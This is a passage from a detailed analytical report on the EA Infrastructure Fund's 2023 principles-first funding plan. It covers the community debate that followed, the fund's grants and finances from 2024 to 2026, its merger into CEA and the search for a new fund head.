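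MacAskill's best guess was that AI safety had become big enough to need its own movement, as global health and animal welfare already had. He wanted far more resources to go to AI safety, but thought it would be a major loss if it took over effective altruism, because AI progress might slow, the problem might stop being neglected, or the case for working on it might be wrong in important ways.

In September, *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (Barnes, 2023) tentatively favoured letting the two communities grow into new fields rather than into each other. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wanted more overlap, because people who worked on animal welfare could study what advanced AI would mean for animals. At EA conferences, another reader, lilly, had met people in global health who were no longer sure they belonged. They could easily leave, since by lilly's rough figures effective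 altruism spent $400 million on global health in 2021, compared with nearly $70 billion of development assistance for health worldwide.

The December plan followed MacAskill's advice by sending AI safety groups to another funder. But it also turned away global health groups, and EA Funds had no other fund open to them. The plan might therefore encourage the departures that lilly feared, leaving a movement even more dominated by AI safety. More convincingly, freedomandutility also argued that a community built around principles should find it easier to change priorities when a cause becomes less neglected or new research supports a different one.

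### Donors' caution and the January questions

Sjir Hoeijmakers agreed that principles-first work lacked funders and planned to seriously consider donating in the new year. Joey expected many people in meta funding to like the idea, but thought many donors would want to see a round or two of grants first. Hoeijmakers might be willing to risk donating before then if EAIF chose its fund managers well. Chris Leong asked how many donors wanted to fund general EA projects and how many wanted fund managers to pick the best community building of any kind, but nobody had figures.

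It was reasonable for donors to wait to see the new grants before giving, but those who did would miss Open Philanthropy's offer to match donations. The offer ran out on 2 February 2024, and EAIF did not plan to start its trial of the new approach until the second quarter.

Among potential grantees, EA Netherlands welcomed the plan most clearly. The national organisation had seen little principles-first funding beyond CEA's grants for community builders, and James Herbert, who had mentioned its draft strategy, was glad to learn of the change in time.

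When the EA Infrastructure Fund invited questions on the forum in January, Jen Baik asked why a dollar given to EAIF should do more good than a dollar given to a GiveWell charity. Barnes offered a rough calculation in which a $1,000 grant persuades one person earning $50,000 a year to give 1% of it to GiveWell's top charities for ten years. That comes to $5,000, or five times the grant. Barnes rightly warned that such multipliers needed a heavy discount. If it took $5,000 to win one such donor, the advantage would disappear. The example also fits the new EAIF badly, because it measures success by money raised for global health, and the plan excluded organisations that raise money only for that.

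Engin Arikan asked what share of past grants had done at least as well as a typical grant to a GiveWell charity. Barnes could not say, because EAIF did not sort its grants into successes and failures. But Barnes believed that the average EAIF grant probably did more good than a typical GiveWell grant, partly because animal welfare and the long-term future might offer better opportunities than global health. Many donors would dispute that, and Barnes acknowledged that the comparison depended on a very large number of assumptions.

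When Jason asked which grants the fund regretted, Parikh named none but said that people usually did worse than they expected in fields where they had little experience, and that ambitious but unreliable grantees caused problems that were easy to overlook. Applicants already inside the community, or with obvious credentials, took much less time to assess, but Parikh thought funding only them would be unhealthy. Parikh sometimes felt that EAIF supported too many weak projects, but then a marginal one would do surprisingly well. Over the previous three months, mostly because money was short, the fund had moved toward projects it felt more confident in. This makes it harder to fund the speculative search for new causes that the December plan had called for.

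The question with the most votes came from CEEALAR, which provides cheap or free housing and desks in the UK for people working on global catastrophic risks. It had failed to get EAIF grants and asked whether the fund saw a role for such places. Parikh, who would not discuss individual applicants, saw value in supporting people early in their careers but worried about putting many junior people together for long periods to work on hard problems. Parikh preferred projects in existing EA hubs, whose residents had good alternatives elsewhere. Siao Si, a former CEEALAR grantee, objected that people in hubs gain least from another place to meet. A house for people working on catastrophic risks would seem to belong with the LTFF under the plan's reasoning about housing for interns, but Parikh did not mention this.

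When asked what applications the fund would like to see, Barnes listed research on priorities, better public communication of EA ideas, and fundraising as personal preferences. Several fundraising organisations were distancing themselves from the EA label, and Barnes feared this would leave community projects without money. EAIF had discussed publishing requests for particular projects, but Barnes said it first needed to think more about its direction.

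## What the fund did from 2024 to 2026

EAIF kept the principles-first focus but skipped much of the work meant to prepare for it. The fund hired people and continued making grants, but it did not find a new chair or publish measures that would let donors judge the new approach.

| Step in the plan | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Refine the vision and define measures | Early 2024 | Later in 2024 Besceli said this was not a priority |
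| Hire more fund managers | Early 2024 | Three people joined during 2024 |
| Make exit grants | Early 2024 | The fund's later updates mention none |
| Appoint a chair | Second quarter of 2024 | Parikh stayed on; CEA advertised for a full-time head in 2026 |
| Run a three-month trial | Second quarter of 2024 | The fund published no results from one |
| Decide whether to continue | July 2024 | Besceli confirmed the focus later in 2024 |

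Parikh had expected the trouble over the chair. In August 2023, EA Funds warned that hiring fund managers was hard and that replacing the chairs of EAIF and the LTFF would be challenging. Even with the new recruits, the fund had little time for strategy. According to Harri Besceli's 2024 update, most fund managers worked about five hours a week and largely assessed applications. Besceli, who worked about 20 hours, was the only one with much time for anything else, and spent a lot of it making sure that applicants got their answers by the promised date.

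### The first grants after the plan

The last EAIF payout report that EA Funds lists covers mid-June 2023 to the end of March 2024, when the fund made 41 grants worth $1,386,854. EA groups received $456,780, related groups such as rationality meetups $312,304, research $216,535, services and infrastructure $179,957, content for the public $78,216, and fundraising projects $53,000. These amounts add up to about $90,000 less than the total, apparently because the breakdown leaves out grants to individuals. Three such grants, all for people changing or exploring careers, came to $89,856.

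The fund had awarded roughly three-quarters of the total before the plan appeared, so the total is little guide to the new policy. The fund awarded about $146,000 a month, far below the $800,000 that Parikh had estimated it could usefully spend. In the months after August 2023, individuals gave about $1.2 million. Open Philanthropy matched about $1 million of that two to one, giving about $2 million of the $3.5 million it had been prepared to give. The fund took in $3.2 million in all and spent far less, so it had $2.3 million in reserve when it reported on these grants.

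Two of the later awards fit the plan well. The larger was $168,000 for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, to improve a model that compares the cost-effectiveness of work in different causes and to add a tool for dividing a budget among them. The fund managers knew of no other public model as broad. Some thought its default values were poorly justified or too conservative, and they doubted that large funders would rely much on a model when making decisions. The managers thought the project was unlikely to succeed but would be very valuable if it did, and they made any renewal depend partly on signs that the model could change funders' decisions.

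The other was $6,050 to release the philosopher Richard Chappell from teaching one course at the University of Miami, so that he had more time for research and public writing on EA ideas. Zhang, who had by then joined EA Funds full-time, worried that the benefits of such work would be diffuse and hard to track, and thought this might be an inherent drawback of the principles-first approach. EAIF could estimate that a Swedish conference cost it $92 per attendee, or that an Amsterdam office it subsidised produced about €30,000 of extra work, but it had no comparable figure for the benefits of philosophical research and writing.

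In its public explanation of Chappell's grant, EAIF said it would like more of the movement's output to resemble Chappell's. A reader, Arden, asked whether the fund therefore believed the whole movement should do more principles-first work. Barnes replied that the wording had lost something in editing, and that the focus mainly reflected EAIF's comparative advantage. Nobody has published figures to test Barnes's guess that the principles-first share of all funding would fall anyway. The argument depended on other funders covering what EAIF gave up, and within a year Open Philanthropy was itself withdrawing from some areas.

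### A focus without a fuller vision

Besceli was conflicted about leaving the vision undeveloped. A fuller one would have helped the fund managers choose between grants and helped donors decide whether to give. But Besceli thought the December post described the focus well enough, and preferred to find out what the community needed and then look for projects to meet those needs. Experience with real projects might well have clarified the focus better than another memo. Without a fuller vision, though, donors who had wanted to see a round or two of grants before deciding whether to give had no agreed standard for judging those grants.

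Alex Barry was working with EAIF on a retrospective evaluation of its past grants. The aim was to find out how valuable the grants had been, how that value was spread among them, what they had led to, and which kinds of grant deserved more money. Besceli planned to publish a version, but in mid-November 2026 the fund's web page still had no link to it. The page did feature five grants "with outstanding outcomes", but five good results among hundreds of grants don't show whether the average grant was worth making.

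By the end of 2024 the fund had more money than it could use. Besceli reported in *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* (hbesceli, 2024) that it had $3.3 million available in November and expected to grant only about $1.4 million over the year. EAIF had mostly waited for applications, and nearly all of them came from small projects asking for less than $150,000. It had also raised its bar for funding and would probably reject some projects it had funded before.

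A commenter, AnonymousTurtle, found it odd that EA Poland was short of money while EAIF was not, and asked whether EAIF thought the projects it rejected were harmful. Besceli replied that it rarely did, and that most rejected projects probably did some good, but less than the same money could do outside EA infrastructure, for instance through one of the other EA Funds. So EAIF was still comparing community projects with work on animals or catastrophic risks, despite its narrower remit.

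In December Jamie Harris, another fund manager, invited applications for anything from under $10,000 to over $500,000. Harris restated the principles-first scope, but told applicants that they did not have to be fully principles-first themselves. The post asked especially for projects in four areas:

- better reasoning and integrity within the movement, a subject Besceli had also written about
- the reputation of effective altruism, on which EAIF had funded little
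- new sources of money, to reduce dependence on Open Philanthropy
- work that Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy's grants, had decided to stop supporting, such as rationality programmes and outreach to people under 18

This list left out the search for new causes, although its neglect had been the most specific complaint in the December 2023 plan. Research comparing causes remained in scope, and EAIF later gave Alfredo Parra $59,000 for research and community building on extreme pain in humans, a problem few people in the movement work on. Barnes had said in January that the fund would probably have to solicit such projects. But when it eventually began soliciting, it mostly asked for help with the movement's own problems.

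One reader, who had left the movement angrily, told Harris that training people to reason better would not cure groupthink. The reader argued that a few funders controlled the money and set a high and unpredictable bar for funding, so people with careers at stake had a strong incentive to repeat the popular view. Harris agreed that the suggested reasoning projects would not do much about this and wondered whether more diverse funding would help. The reader thought it would, but perhaps not enough. EAIF was one of those few funders, and it still had no firm public criteria.

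### CEA's version of principles-first

In August 2024 Zach Robinson, CEA's new chief executive, committed CEA to a principles-first approach as well. Robinson argued that people who share principles but work on different causes learn from one another, and cited AI safety advocates who had asked animal welfare campaigners how to pressure companies. In a 2019 survey of the community, 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Robinson became interested in AI safety through a job at Open Philanthropy and long conversations with people in the movement, after a friend had tried directly for years and failed. This is evidence that a broad community can change minds, but not that it changed them for the better or that separate movements for each cause would have recruited fewer good people.

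Besceli saw a lot of similarity between CEA's approach and EAIF's but did not commit the fund to CEA's version. The main difference was that EAIF had proposed to turn away groups devoted to a single cause, whereas Robinson wanted CEA to be principles-first without being "principles only", and expected AI safety to keep receiving the most attention. At CEA's main conferences in 2023, a third of the main-stage content covered several causes. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risk, 21% global health and 15% animal welfare. A fund can leave a cause to others more easily than a conference can, because a conference has to divide its stage time somehow.

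Robinson said that in reaching that balance, CEA gave weight to the views of experienced people in the movement, including those surveyed at the Meta Coordination Forum. Robinson acknowledged that if these people favoured existential risk, CEA might invite more like them the next time, and their answers would then seem to confirm the choice. Robinson also acknowledged that a funder's priorities were one reason CEA had held a conference on catastrophic risks in early 2024.

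A commenter thought Robinson had still underestimated the influence of funders, because the work CEA can get money for affects who wants to work there, and its staff then choose which experts to trust. The commenter added that existential risk had not become more important when Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, began giving money away, and that funders were free to pay for recruitment to one cause as long as they did not call it general EA. On this view, nobody should judge a principles-first organiser by the causes that group members choose. The objection applied less to EAIF than to CEA, because after the matching offer ended, Open Philanthropy paid for EAIF's operations but not its grants.

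### Cause-specific grants in 2024 and 2025

*Marginal Funding at EAIF* (Besceli, 2025) divides the fund's 40 grants from 2024 by area, and is the best evidence on whether EAIF stopped funding single causes.

| Area | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other EA services and infrastructure | $414,210 | 29% |
| EA groups | $375,700 | 26% |
| Research | $249,811 | 18% |
| EA-related content | $154,800 | 11% |
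| Effective giving | $134,488 | 9% |
| Community building for one cause or career path | $86,574 | 6% |
| Individuals | $9,000 | 1% |

The 6% share is low, but it is unclear whether it had fallen. About a fifth of the grant money from June 2023 to March 2024, a period that overlaps with this one, went to community building for a single cause or career path. Most of that was one grant of $233,000, made six months before the plan, for career advice and community building among British civil servants. Without that grant, the earlier share was also about 6%.

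The cause-specific category also omits grants that the plan seems to rule out. In 2024 EAIF gave $184,000 to CEEALAR, a housing project for people working on catastrophic risks, which had asked in January why its applications kept failing. The grant was more than twice the size of the cause-specific category, so Besceli must have counted it elsewhere, probably as infrastructure. Adding it to the cause-specific category would raise that category's share to 19%. The grant is defensible because CEEALAR's residents may work on several risks, but under the plan's rule for interns' housing it would have belonged with the LTFF.

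Money became tight again in 2025. According to the EA Infrastructure Fund's *Update: EAIF is now more funding constrained*, published in May, Open Philanthropy had stepped back from some areas and established organisations were coming to EAIF instead. EAIF had given $393,510 to one of them, which it did not name. The organisation had worked with hundreds of participants, and some of its alumni had published AI alignment papers at leading conferences. The grant shows EAIF filling gaps left by Open Philanthropy, the reverse of the division of labour behind the plan. It does not prove that EAIF had gone back to funding AI safety groups, because the organisation may have been a general programme for talented people. The fund also mentioned results in policy.

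The fund had also begun looking for applicants. It had spent less than a week of full-time work on this, and thought the effort had been worthwhile. The founder of Ark Philanthropy, which advises very rich donors, said these efforts had persuaded her to apply, and EAIF gave the organisation $280,265. EAIF also gave Rethink Wellbeing $50,000 for a mental health programme for about 175 members of the movement. Using its own model, Rethink Wellbeing predicted gains worth about 30 years of full-time work, or roughly two extra months from each participant. EAIF acknowledged that this might be a little optimistic. If the gains were only a tenth as large, the grant would cost about $17,000 per year of work gained, which could still be good value if the participants' work is as important as the fund believes.

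By late November 2025, EAIF had made 34 grants that year, worth $2.4 million. Besceli expected the total to reach $2.8 million by the end of the year, close to the $2.5 million forecast a year earlier. The average grant had doubled to about $70,000. To spend the same amount in 2026, the fund needed to raise $1.9 million. Besceli gave no table for 2025 but wrote that the breakdown was similar to 2024's. The anonymous grant made up 16% of the money, so it was probably not in the cause-specific category either.

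Besceli also cited community building for particular causes and career paths as an ordinary example of how EAIF helps people choose careers. The plan had proposed stopping such work altogether, so the fund had not fully carried it out. At most, the fund had become "less inclined" to support such work, as its public statements in 2024 put it. Someone could classify EAIF's awards one by one using EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which covers all four funds up to 2025, but the fund has not published such an analysis. In November 2025 Besceli promised a payout report within a few months. A year later, the fund's page listed no report after the one covering the period up to March 2024.

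That page still described EAIF's scope as including "a broad range of projects" in global wellbeing and longtermism, as well as work that spans causes. It did not mention the principles-first focus, although one of Parikh's main reasons for that focus had been to make the fund easier for donors to understand. Giving What We Can, which promotes effective giving and takes donations for EAIF, now describes the fund as one it previously recommended.

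### Back inside CEA

In April 2025 Parikh, Robinson and CEA's chief of staff announced in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that the two organisations would merge on 1 July. Effective Ventures was closing down, and each would otherwise have had to set up as an independent charity. That would have been hard for EA Funds, which moved more than $10 million a year across several countries with two full-time employees. CEA was already building the legal and financial teams it needed. The merger took effect on time, although the new organisation was still part of Effective Ventures in early 2026. The merger also stopped EA Funds from processing new grants for two months in the summer of 2025.

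Donations to each fund remained reserved for that fund's grants, and fund managers still recommended which grants to make, subject to CEA's legal and financial checks. Caleb and colleagues acknowledged that projects competing with CEA might find it harder to get money, and that they could not rule out bias among grantmakers who now worked for CEA. This matters more for EAIF than for the other three funds, because CEA runs groups, conferences and online discussion. EA Funds had distanced itself from Open Philanthropy in 2023 to give small projects a more independent funder, but in 2025 it joined CEA, which relied on Open Philanthropy for much of its own funding.

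In its progress report of February 2026, CEA described EAIF, the LTFF and the Global Health and Development Fund as in "maintenance mode" until they had full-time leaders. CEA's model was the Animal Welfare Fund, which had raised $9.9 million in 2025 under a full-time chair, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. That record supports the case for full-time leaders, but animal welfare is also much easier to explain to donors than movement infrastructure.

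In March CEA announced that EA Funds would take over its Community Building Grants, which pay for professional EA groups in selected cities and countries. CEA had found that most of the programme's benefit came from the money, and it phased out the retreats and regular calls that came with the grants. The programme is closed to new applicants, so other city and national groups still have to apply to EAIF. Coefficient Giving finances the grants, which remain separate from EAIF's money, but the future head of EAIF will most likely manage both. That person would then oversee the two main sources of salaries for local organisers, which could make decisions more consistent but would leave rejected groups with fewer alternatives.

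The search for that person began in April. In CEA's *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement*, Loic Watine, who had become director of EA Funds in January, called the post one of the most important hires of the year. Watine described EAIF's future focus as "an open question" and left the new head to decide which grants to prioritise, how to position the fund among other funders, and how to make a compelling case to donors. Parikh had set out to answer the same questions in 2023. Watine gave cause prioritisation, community building, fundraising and the communication of EA ideas as examples of the fund's work, but did not restate the exclusion of single-cause projects.

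In its advert, *Head of the EA Infrastructure Fund*, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) asks for someone who "leads with principles rather than fixed conclusions" about which causes matter most. Applications were originally due by 22 April 2026, but the advert was still on a job site on 23 November. The base salary in the United States had risen to $203,433, from $143,123 in an earlier version. CEA had also changed how it set pay outside the United States, so the increase may reflect a general policy as much as difficulty filling the post. By early December, no appointment or new strategy had been announced.
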